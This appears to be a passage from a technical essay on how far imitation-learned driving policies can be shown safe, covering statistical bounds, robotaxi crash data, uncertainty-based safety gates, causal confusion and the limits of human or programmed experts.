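A margin of five percentage points is much too wide for a road. Even if a policy never failed in 738 drives, Hoeffding's inequality would still allow a failure rate of one in twenty. The inequality has to hold for every possible value of p, and we can get a much stronger bound when there are no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n drives without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So after 738 drives without a failure, p is at most about 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

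The rule applies only when no drive fails. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, a trial needs 299 drives with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. The testers must choose the number of drives in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they can keep driving until the count looks good enough.

For events that can happen at any time, the rule applies to hours or kilometres instead of drives. Ten logged hours without a collision would give Kieto's policy an upper bound of 0.3 collisions per hour. At the 18 miles per hour of its training drives, that bound still allows one collision every 97 km.

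Trials can provide more information per hour if they start in difficult situations. Kieto proposes placing the car 1, 2 or 3 metres to either side of the lane centre, pointing straight ahead or 15 or 30 degrees to either side, and checking whether it returns to its lane within five seconds. There are 30 combinations, and 299 successful runs of each would show that recovery from it fails at most 1% of the time. The runs would take only about 12.5 hours of simulated driving and would directly test whether the policy shrinks deviations. Kieto has not yet run the test.

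### Claims from fifty trials

Tests on real robots often use 50 runs or fewer. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get the strongest valid claim from so few runs. After k successes in n runs, the method finds the success rate below which k or more successes would have been unlikely, and uses it as a lower bound. The usual version, the Clopper-Pearson bound, is slightly too cautious because successes come only in whole numbers. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the confidence exactly 95% and the bound as tight as possible. Because that number is random, two teams with the same count can report slightly different bounds.

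One test used a cloned policy for a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 runs (76%). The method guarantees a success rate of at least 64.1%, while a one-sided Hoeffding bound would guarantee only 58.7%. With another red object in view, the policy succeeded in 4 of 50 runs (8%), and the guaranteed minimum was 3.5%.

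People are poor at guessing which changes will affect a policy's performance. In simulation, one policy performed much worse when the colours of a can and the floor were changed, but changing the colour of a cube made little difference to another. Vincent and colleagues therefore argue for testing policies directly in the new conditions.

The same approach can bound a continuous measurement, such as the smallest gap between the car and other vehicles on each drive. A standard inequality says that, with 95% confidence, the true share of drives below any given gap exceeds the observed share by at most

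$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

which is about 17 percentage points for 50 drives. The limit applies to every gap at once, so a good average cannot hide a large group of near misses. Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter version. Neither version says much about rare events, because 50 drives can't exclude a dangerous gap on one drive in ten.

### Road deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even very long trials reveal little. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, lists RAND's benchmark rates for human drivers in the United States. Dividing 3 by each rate gives the distance a fleet would have to cover without a single event to show, with 95% confidence, that it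 is no worse than the benchmark:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Distance without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million miles |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million miles |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million miles |

The benchmarks are about a decade old, and the distances are inversely proportional to them. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, for example, the first distance would be 250 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the original benchmark would average about three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would pass the test only one time in twenty.

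It takes far longer to show that a fleet is somewhat safer than humans. Over 5 billion miles, the benchmark predicts 54.5 deaths, and a fleet that is 20% safer would have 43.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6. A gap of 10.9 deaths is just enough for 95% confidence, so chance variation would leave such a fleet short of that threshold about half the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 228 years to cover the distance.

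Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions. If nobody died over that distance, the death rate could still be about 27 times the benchmark.

### PAC-Bayes guarantees for new environments

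A trial on one road gives no direct evidence about the next. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, proved a guarantee for environments a policy has never met, as long as they come from the same source as the ones used in training. Their method has two stages:

1. A network learns from the expert's demonstrations. It takes a few random numbers as an extra input, and each choice of these numbers gives a slightly different policy. Drawing them from a standard normal distribution gives a distribution over policies, $P_0$.
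2. The policies practise in N fresh environments, and training adjusts the distribution of the random numbers to reduce failures. The result is a new distribution, P.

The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost in new environments satisfies

$$C_{\mathrm{new}}(P) \le C_{\mathrm{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

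If a failure has a cost of 1 and a success a cost of 0, the expected cost is the failure rate. The KL divergence measures how far the second stage has moved the policies from those learned by imitation, and the guarantee weakens as this divergence grows. But the formula does not include the discrepancy from the expert, so a policy that copies the expert closely but frequently fails gets a poor guarantee.

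With N = 500, δ = 0.01 and no change in the distribution, the square root is 0.092, so the formula allows a failure rate about nine percentage points higher than in training. A divergence of 10 raises this margin to 13.6 points. Reducing it to one point with no change in the distribution would take about 54,000 environments. Ren and colleagues calculate their final guarantees with a tighter version of the formula.

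| Task (training environments) | Guaranteed success | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs (500) | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes, easy (1,000) | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80%, 87%, 93% |
| Pushing boxes, hard (1,000) | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Indoor navigation (1,000) | 74.1% | 79.9% | – |

The guarantees held in simulation and were only five to eight percentage points below the measured success rates. On the real arm, two of the three sets of easy pushing runs fell short of the guarantee. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in how real boxes move caused the shortfall. It could also be due to chance, since the three sets together had 39 successes in 45 runs, or 87%. In any case, the theorem covers only the simulated environments, because real boxes come from a different source.

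None of these tasks involved a car. A guarantee that a robot will reach its goal 74% of the time is informative for navigating among chairs and tables, but driving on roads requires failure rates thousands of times lower. The guarantee is also an average over environments, so it allows a policy to fail every time in a rare kind of environment.

### The conditions sampled and the version tested

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the policy will face. Suppose a policy completes 1,000 drives without a failure, 10 of them in rain. Its failure rate in that mix of weather is at most 0.3%. For rain alone, the ten successes show only that the rate is at most 26%. If the car then moves to a city where it rains on a third of the drives, the trial results are compatible with an overall failure rate of nearly 9%.

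The drives must also be independent. A hundred drives past the same parked truck show that the policy can pass that truck, but they are little more evidence about trucks in general than one drive would be. Vincent and colleagues warn that even fading daylight during a series of runs breaks the independence assumption. They recommend writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run.

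Engineers would naturally retrain the policy on its failures after a trial, but as with AdaRIP's updates, the earlier results then no longer apply. Strictly, the count of trials starts again at zero. Engineers can argue that two versions are similar enough to share evidence, but that argument depends on the system's internal workings, which the fourth view is meant to avoid relying on. Trials are easier to repeat in simulation, but the claim then covers only the simulator.

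### What robotaxi crashes show about imitation

Robotaxi fleets now cover distances that were out of reach in 2016, but they do so while serving the public, not in trials before release. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024, and another 186 so far in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The count rose because there were more cars. Waymo's reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026. Of the 186 crashes, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still, and just over 80% caused no apparent injury. Human drivers would probably not have reported most of them, so comparing Waymo's crash count directly with theirs would be unfair to Waymo.

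Serious injuries allow a better comparison. Waymo says its cars drove 67 million miles in Los Angeles without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury, and that human drivers would have had 11 serious-injury crashes over the same distance. By the zero-failure rule, zero events are compatible with an expected number of up to three. If Waymo's figure of 11 is right, its serious-injury crash rate is therefore at most about 27% of the human rate, with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence that the fleet as a whole has fewer such crashes than human drivers on those roads. But the estimate is Waymo's own, the miles probably span many software versions, and experts told the Los Angeles Times that the data come from controlled environments with mild weather. Sceptics also point out that companies have a reason to underreport incidents.

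There are still too few deaths to support a firm conclusion. At the RAND benchmark rate, 67 million miles of driving would lead to 0.7 deaths on average, so an average human record over that distance would include none about half the time. Waymo gives its total distance as more than 110,000 times the length of Route 66, or roughly 270 million miles. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving its cars, in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Three deaths is almost exactly what the benchmark predicts for this distance, but with so few deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the benchmark to three times as high. The comparison also favours human drivers, because the benchmark counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while the Waymo count includes every death in a crash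 that involved one of its cars.

Drawing a conclusion about imitation is even harder. Waymo combined it with other training methods in both ChauffeurNet and its later system with reinforcement learning. The published descriptions of these research systems don't show how much of a 2026 robotaxi's driving comes from imitation. Comparing crash counts for Waymo, Zoox and Tesla can't isolate the effect of imitation either, because the companies' cars also differ in their sensors and other software.

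Even a full account of the training would not show how much the safeguards contribute. Suppose one company's planner proposes a dangerous path every 1,000 miles, and its safeguards stop 999 out of 1,000. Another company's planner proposes one every 100,000 miles, and its safeguards stop nine out of ten. Both fleets crash once per million miles, although the second planner is a hundred times safer. To reveal this difference, the companies would have to publish how often the safeguards override the planner, or test the planner in simulation with the safeguards switched off.

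## Does uncertainty rise where danger lies?

Every gate or planner that acts on a policy's uncertainty relies on that uncertainty being highest where a mistake would do the most harm. An ensemble doesn't guarantee this, because its variance measures how much the networks' outputs differ, while the danger depends on the car's surroundings and how much room it has for error.

### The argument from familiarity to safety

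Careful drivers keep their distance from walls, verges and other cars, so their logs contain few states close to a crash. The networks' outputs tend to differ more in states that are rare in the logs. High variance should therefore mark the states close to a crash, even though the car has no definition of a crash.

Menda and colleagues tested the link between sparse data and high variance on a toy problem. They trained ten networks on eight points of a wavy curve and compared the networks' spread with that of a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. After scaling, the two spreads looked much alike, but a curve with a single input is much simpler than a camera image. They assume that danger is linked to sparse data, and expect this to hold where the expert is designed to keep a safety margin.

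A gate that stops the car when uncertainty is high needs uncertainty to be high in dangerous states and low in harmless ones. Otherwise, the car can crash without warning or stop unnecessarily. The variance must also reliably measure how unfamiliar a state is.

### Familiar states that are dangerous

The one-line model shows why low uncertainty gives little assurance of safety at a bottleneck, such as a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. With a = 0.9 and a push of 5 cm per step, the deviation approaches 50 cm, which fits within an ordinary lane's margin of 85 cm. With only 30 cm of clearance, the car touches a parked car at step 9, in under a second, although the policy may be equally certain in both places. Uncertainty estimates how large the discrepancy might be, not how large a push the car can tolerate, which here falls from 8.5 cm to 3 cm per step.

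Menda and colleagues acknowledge that the doubt rule does not limit the policy's error in sufficiently familiar states. The discrepancy rule does, but it needs an expert. A designer could instead lower the doubt threshold as the clearance shrinks, but the car would then need to measure the clearance, whereas doubt was appealing because it needed no model of the danger.

Menda and colleagues did not measure a failure rate at bottlenecks. HG-DAgger tested a similar situation, weaving between stationary cars, and its policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre even when it started in states with low doubt. The experiment checked doubt only at the start, so some of these collisions may have happened after doubt had risen.

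### Unfamiliar states that are harmless

Filos and colleagues trained their driving networks without hills, yet even a single network completed 70% of its runs on hills. A car that stopped at every unfamiliar hill would have stopped unnecessarily in most of these runs.

A planner's candidate paths can differ for reasons unrelated to the road. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures how much these paths differ in the CARLA simulator. In one example, shortly before a collision, the paths differed in how far the car would travel, which is a useful warning. But they also spread sideways when the forecast extended past the navigation system's target point, because the planner had no instruction for what to do after it.

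In their 2018 simulator tests, Michelmore and colleagues let the car drive until it crashed, then compared the mutual information before crashes with its level in normal driving. The threshold they chose caught 73% of crashes three seconds ahead, but also gave an alarm in 28% of normal samples. If one moment in 1,000 came three seconds before a crash, there would be about 383 false alarms for each true one. Their own network crashed up to once per lap, so a larger share of its alarms were correct. The ratio gets worse as the policy improves, because there are fewer crashes to detect while the false alarms continue.

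### Errors that all the networks share

An ensemble can detect an error only if its networks disagree about it. When a misleading cue in the log predicts the expert's action well, all the networks may learn to use it, as ALVINN learned to use the ditch on the right of its road.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on the driver's log can reach a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The same network trained with the dashboard masked out learns to respond to the pedestrian. Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

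A policy that takes the car's recent motion as input is prone to the same mistake. Suppose a driver brakes for two seconds out of every 40, and the log has ten frames per second. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in only two frames out of 400, when the braking starts and when it ends. It is right 99.5% of the time on the log, but when it drives by itself it never starts to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where humans look to train policies on the right cues, still describes causal confusion as common.

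De Haan and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' driving results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two policies had the same architecture, but only one received the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's actions on recordings it was not trained on, so lower is better.

| Policy | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
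| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The extra information improved the predictions but made the driving worse. There were nearly twice as many collisions, although the ranges overlap. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the Atari game Pong. When they displayed the previous action on the screen, the policy had a lower error on held-out recordings but scored lower in play.

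These driving figures come from single policies, so we can only infer how an ensemble would behave. But training five networks with the same loss on the same log favors reliance on the brake light in all of them. If all five rely on it, none will brake for the pedestrian, and the variance between them will be close to zero.

De Haan and colleagues address this by creating disagreement on purpose. They divide the observation into n factors, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, and train one network to act on any subset of them, which gives $2^n$ policies. A policy that receives only the brake light and one that receives only the pedestrian agree throughout the log, but they disagree when a pedestrian appears and the light is off. The researchers ask the expert about the states with the most disagreement and use the answers to identify which factors matter. This took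 far fewer expert answers than DAgger. However, separating a camera image into such factors is difficult, and the copycat paper points out that the method's demonstrations used simplified environments with the misleading cue added deliberately.

### Uncertainty estimates in new conditions

An uncertainty estimate can also be accurate on familiar data and wrong elsewhere. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right in about 80% of the cases in which it is 80% confident. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which groups N predictions by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

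$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group b. If half of the predictions have 90% confidence but are right only 70% of the time, and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the error is 0.10.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well image classifiers stay calibrated when the data change. They trained classifiers on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of the calibration error over these distortions.

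| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on ordinary and mildly distorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones. Ensembles did best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but every method's estimates got worse as the distortion increased. On data about online ad clicks, the ensemble's median error was 0.100, no better than a single network's 0.097. In a test that mixed known types of bacteria with unknown ones, even the best method was right less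 than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

A doubt threshold has the same weakness, although none of these tasks is driving and the variance of a steering angle is not a probability. Engineers choose the threshold from the drives they have, and a variance that accompanied little risk on those roads may accompany much more in snow. The estimate can therefore be least reliable in the conditions the gate is meant to detect.

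Engineers can train uncertainty estimates on the changes they expect. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated 13 camera and lidar faults, such as mud on the lens, and trained a network to raise its uncertainty in proportion to the damage. In the more severe cases, the uncertainty rose to at least 3.2 times its normal level for 12 of the faults, but to only 1.1 times for a shift in the camera's colours. The colour shifts were mild, and Tao and colleagues say that further driving tests are needed to tell whether the weak response matters. The experiment shows only that the estimates respond to the kinds of fault used in training, and not whether they warn of collisions.

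### Does uncertainty predict collisions?

A car on the road has no expert to compare itself with, so it can't calculate its imitation error. The closest substitute is the likelihood, which is the policy's estimate of how probable the planned path would be for the expert. In the crash test of Filos and colleagues, the ensemble's variance gave a useful warning four seconds before a crash, but a single network's likelihood did not. Imitation error can be calculated on recorded driving, and Aich and colleagues found that weighting it by uncertainty made it a better predictor of driving performance in CARLA. Uncertainty therefore seems to add information that the plain error lacks.

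How well uncertainty predicts danger depends on the measure. Michelmore and colleagues labelled 200 images by hand as safe or unsafe, according to whether the predicted steering would take the car off the road within about three seconds. They calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a random unsafe image has a higher uncertainty than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. The variance of the steering angle reached only 0.64. Mutual information reached 0.77, in a second network that chose among 200 ranges of steering angle. The 0.64 is discouraging for gates such as EnsembleDAgger's, which use the variance of the action, although Michelmore and colleagues estimated the variance with dropout rather than an ensemble.

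An ensemble did only slightly better in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). For the VAD planner on nuScenes recordings, the ensemble's AUC was 0.70, while the best predictor in the comparison, RM-G, reached 0.91. At thresholds that caught half of the collisions, 21% of the ensemble's alarms were correct, compared with 47% of RM-G's. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show how either alarm performs once the planner's own errors have moved the car.

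The strongest evidence that uncertainty rises with danger comes from policies that did not learn by imitation. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) trained simulated cars by having them drive among one another, then sorted 113,000 episodes into ten equal groups by dropout uncertainty. The share of episodes that failed, through a collision, a road departure or not finishing, rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. A simple formula fitted on 1,000 training maps converted uncertainty into a probability of failure, with a calibration error of only 0.014 on 10,000 new maps.

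Even so, a gate based on this signal would miss many failures. Each of the nine less uncertain groups had a failure rate of at least 1.01%, so stopping the most uncertain tenth of episodes would miss at least 38% of all failures, and up to 89% if the rates in most of the other groups were close to the highest. The test also ranks whole episodes, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty rose early enough for a fallback to act. The result may not carry over to cloned policies either, because, unlike self-play policies, they aren't trained in the states their own mistakes lead to.

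### What conformal calibration adds

Conformal calibration is a statistical method that turns doubt into a limit on the discrepancy with a known probability, without assuming that the variance is accurate. It needs n states, kept out of training, for which the expert's action is known. For each of them, the designers divide the policy's error by its doubt, here the standard deviation σ across the ensemble:

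$$r_i = \frac{|\pi(s_i) - \pi^*(s_i)|}{\sigma(s_i)}$$

They sort these ratios from smallest to largest and set q to the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. In a new state from the same source, the discrepancy is at most qσ with probability at least 1 − α. For example, with 99 states and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest ratio. The new state's ratio is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q. If q is 3 and the standard deviation σ is 0.2 degrees, the limit is 0.6 degrees. An overconfident ensemble gets a larger q because its standard deviations are too small.

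This turns the doubt threshold into a limit on the discrepancy. If a proof from control theory holds for discrepancies up to η, the policy may act wherever qσ is at most η. But the proof needs the limit to hold in every state, and the conformal guarantee holds only on average across states. If narrow streets make up 5% of the states, the limit can fail in all of them even though it holds 90% of the time overall. Calibration also doesn't detect causal confusion, because a policy that brakes when its own brake light comes on makes few errors on held-out recordings.

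The guarantee fails on the road because of covariate shift. The calibration states come from the expert's drives, but the policy's own actions take the car into different ones. Suppose a quarter of the states the car reaches are of a kind that never occurs in the expert's drives. The guarantee doesn't cover those, so if the other three quarters match the calibration data, the overall guarantee falls from 90% to 67.5%. The share of unfamiliar states grows as the car deviates further from the expert's driving.

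Designers could calibrate on the policy's own drives, with the expert labelling each state. But if they use q to set the gate, the car hands over control at different moments and reaches different states, so the calibration data again fail to match the states it encounters. Retraining the policy has the same effect. The guarantee can hold if the designers first freeze the policy and its gate, then treat each whole drive as one example and use the largest ratio on that drive. With 99 such drives, the resulting limit holds at every step of a new drive with 90% probability, as long as the conditions stay the same. Raising that probability to 99.9% takes at least 999 drives.

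### Counting failures below the threshold

Whether a gate based on doubt works depends on how often serious failures occur while doubt is below the threshold. Testers can measure this in a simulator by recording the policy's doubt while it drives with the gate switched off. The gate would not affect the car's driving until doubt first reached the threshold, so it would not have prevented any crash before that point. Nor would it have prevented a crash that followed too soon for the fallback to help.

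The number of missed failures per kilometre driven can support a safety claim. The share of failures missed is not enough, because its importance depends on how often the policy fails. If a policy crashes once every 1,000 km and its alarm misses 27% of crashes, as in the 2018 simulator tests, the policy still crashes without warning about once every 3,700 km. Testers would also have to report the false-alarm rate, because a gate that never lets the policy drive would miss no failures.

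By the zero-failure rule, a test must cover about 300,000 km without a missed failure to show with 95% confidence that missed failures occur less than once per 100,000 km. That distance would have to include plenty of narrow streets, weather absent from training, and situations in which familiar cues are misleading. A low average rate over easy roads would not show whether uncertainty rises where the argument from familiarity is weakest.

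The existing figures only approximate this measurement. HG-DAgger's collision rates are per kilometre, but the doubt was known only at the start of each run. Michelmore and colleagues compared samples from before crashes with samples of normal driving, but did not report missed crashes per kilometre. The self-play test has by far the most data, but it counts unfinished drives along with collisions and gives only one uncertainty level per episode.

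## Is the expert a safe standard?

A gate based on doubt can at best detect when the policy departs from its expert, so it gives no protection when the expert is wrong. A bound on discrepancy gives none either, because it limits only how much worse the policy can be than the expert.

### The expert's share of the failures

Suppose a drive costs 1 if it ends in a crash or a road departure and 0 otherwise, so that the expected cost is the failure rate F. The theorem that Ross and colleagues used for DAgger's linear bound then becomes

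$$F(\pi) \le F(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

As before, T is the number of steps, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the expected cost, and ε is the policy's error rate on its own drives. With T = 600, ε = 0.0001 and u = 0.01, the discrepancy term uTε is 0.0006, or 60 failures in 100,000 drives.

If the expert is a program that fails in 1% of drives, the bound is 1,060 failures in 100,000 drives, of which 60 come from the discrepancy term. Halving that term lowers the bound to 1,030, or by less than 3%. If the expert fails only once in 100,000 drives, the same halving lowers the bound from 61 to 31.

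When the expert is a program, its own failures can easily account for most of the policy's failures. AIM's policy failed in 18% of test drives and its expert in 16%, so matching the expert exactly would have lowered the policy's failure rate by only two percentage points. When the expert is human, the discrepancy between policy and expert usually matters far more than the expert's own failures. At RAND's benchmark rate, human drivers have one reported crash about every 850,000 km, while the later PilotNet needed a takeover every 500 km. Even if only one takeover in a hundred prevented a crash, PilotNet without takeovers would have crashed about 17 times as often as a human.

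The inequality is an upper bound, so a policy can do better than its expert, but the bound doesn't guarantee this. Guaranteeing a nearly optimal policy requires assuming a nearly optimal expert. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), for example, assumes that the expert's expected reward is within a small margin of the best possible.

### Lapses and habits

Imitation can remove some human errors. If 99 drivers hold the wheel straight at some point and one drifts by 5 degrees, a policy trained on squared error will steer by only 0.05 degrees. In this case, the policy is safer because it differs from the careless driver.

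Habits that most drivers share are a bigger problem. Suppose most drivers roll through a certain stop sign at walking pace. A policy that does the same has no discrepancy from the expert, the networks in an ensemble agree, and training on more recordings only reinforces the habit.

Designers can leave out only the bad demonstrations they recognise. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, kept only the drives in which their human expert completed the task. This filter excludes crashes but keeps risky drives that happened to end well. The expert deliberately demonstrated two ways to turn left across heavy simulated traffic, a conservative one of stopping to wait for a gap and an aggressive one of nudging forward until other cars gave way.

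The aggressive style was easier to learn. Huang and colleagues suggest it may have exploited the simulated drivers' tendency to yield even when the car broke safety requirements. An expert's success therefore depends partly on how other drivers respond, and the same behaviour may be much less safe among drivers who don't yield.

### Few emergencies to copy

Most recorded driving is uneventful. Suppose a two-second emergency occurs once in 10,000 one-minute drives. At ten steps per second, the emergency takes up 20 of the 6 million recorded steps. Getting all 20 wrong would add only 1 in 300,000 to a policy's error rate on the log, but the policy might crash in every emergency.

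*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of this scarcity at Waymo, using over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco cut into ten-second segments. A classifier scored the difficulty of each segment by predicting whether a Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in a simulation of the same scene. A cloned policy trained on all 6.4 million training segments collided or left the road in 9.7% of the hardest 1% of test scenes.

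Training on the hardest tenth of segments reduced this to 5.8%, but training on only the hardest hundredth, about 40,000 segments, raised it to 7.7%. Choosing difficult recordings helps, but imitation also needs many of them. Lu and colleagues add that human driving in such scenes may be far from ideal.

### Experts who pass on different sides

As at a fork in the road, averaging two safe experts can produce an unsafe copy. Suppose half of the drivers pass an obstacle by steering 10 degrees left and half by steering 10 degrees right. For a policy that steers at angle *a*, the expected squared error is

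$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-10)^2 = a^2 + 100$$

The error is smallest at *a* = 0, where it is 100, compared with 200 for always passing on the left or always on the right. Minimizing the error therefore produces a policy that drives straight at the obstacle instead of passing safely on either side, as Michelmore and colleagues warned.

Differences in timing cause the same problem. If one driver enters a junction at 4 metres per second and another stops at the line, a policy that averages them enters at 2 metres per second, which neither driver would do. Huang and colleagues avoided this by training separate policies for the aggressive and conservative styles.

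A policy can also predict a probability for each option and take the most likely one. Michelmore and colleagues did this in 2019 experiments by dividing the steering range into intervals. But if left and right are almost equally likely, a small change in the image can reverse the choice. A car that switches sides at every step ends up going roughly straight. Planning a whole path at once reduces this risk. The ambiguity also decreases once the car is well to the left, because all the logged drivers in that position continued left.

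When several experts are imperfect and differ from one another, someone has to decide which to follow. Rahmani and colleagues mention MEGA-DAgger, an extension of DAgger for this situation.

### Adding a reward for safety

A reward can tell the policy that collisions are bad even in scenes no human demonstrated. Waymo's method, BC-SAC, looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

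The first part is the expected reward R when the policy drives in a simulator, with later rewards counting slightly less because γ is below 1. The second part is high when the policy gives the recorded human actions in D a high probability, and λ sets the weight of this part. Both parts guide the policy in states like those in the log, but the reward provides most of the guidance in other states.

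The reward is 0 while the car is at least a metre from other vehicles and at least a metre inside the road edge, and falls below 0 as the car gets closer to either. At 40 cm from another vehicle, for example, the penalty is 0.6. The policy has to learn everything else by imitation, such as following traffic rules and driving smoothly.

Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with cloning, closed-loop imitation (an adversarial method in which the policy also drives in the simulator during training), and reinforcement learning on the reward alone. They trained all four on the hardest tenth of the data.

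| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. Across all scenes it had no advantage, and it covered less of the route. Adding a reward is therefore most justified where demonstrations are scarce. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the driving much less safe, but a large one made the driving worse.

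Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's, a vehicle replaying its recorded movements ran into the car, so the simulator was partly the cause. BC-SAC also had 7 collisions after entering the wrong lane or merging badly, while closed-loop imitation had none. BC-SAC's reward had no terms for lanes or right of way.

These results are weak evidence that the human experts were unsafe. At RAND's benchmark rate, 100,000 miles of human driving would include about 0.2 reported crashes, so the recorded drivers can't account for failure rates of several percent. The reward mainly reduced failures that came from copying humans badly in rare scenes, and those failures belong to the discrepancy term.

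### Expert priors and expert advice

Huang and colleagues also combined imitation with a reward, but varied the strength of the imitation with uncertainty. They trained five networks on 40 human drives per task. Each network predicts a normal distribution over actions. They merged the five distributions into one, the expert prior, whose variance is the average of the five variances plus the variance among the five means. The prior is therefore wide where human behaviour varies and where the networks disagree.

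A new policy then learned by trial and error in a simulator. It received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, minus a penalty for leaving the prior:

$$\bar r = r - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{E})$$

Here $\pi^E$ is the prior. If its mean differs from the policy's mean by g and its standard deviation is σ, the difference adds g²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence. For a policy that sets a target speed 5 metres per second below the prior's mean, this term is 50 when σ is 0.5. With the paper's α of 0.002, the resulting penalty is 0.1 per step. At ten steps per second, the penalty over one second is about as large as that for a collision. If σ is 5, the penalty over one second is only 0.01.

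EnsembleDAgger takes control away from the policy when its networks disagree. Here, disagreement instead gives the policy more freedom to search for better behavior, which is acceptable because the search happens in a simulator. Each figure below is the success rate over 50 test drives in new traffic.

| Method | Left turn, aggressive expert | Left turn, conservative expert | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
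| Cloning | 72% | 70% | 36% |
| Reward alone | 78% | 78% | 74% |
| Prior of fixed width | 90% | 84% | 66% |
| Prior from one network | 96% | 90% | 72% |
| Prior from five networks | 96% | 96% | 84% |

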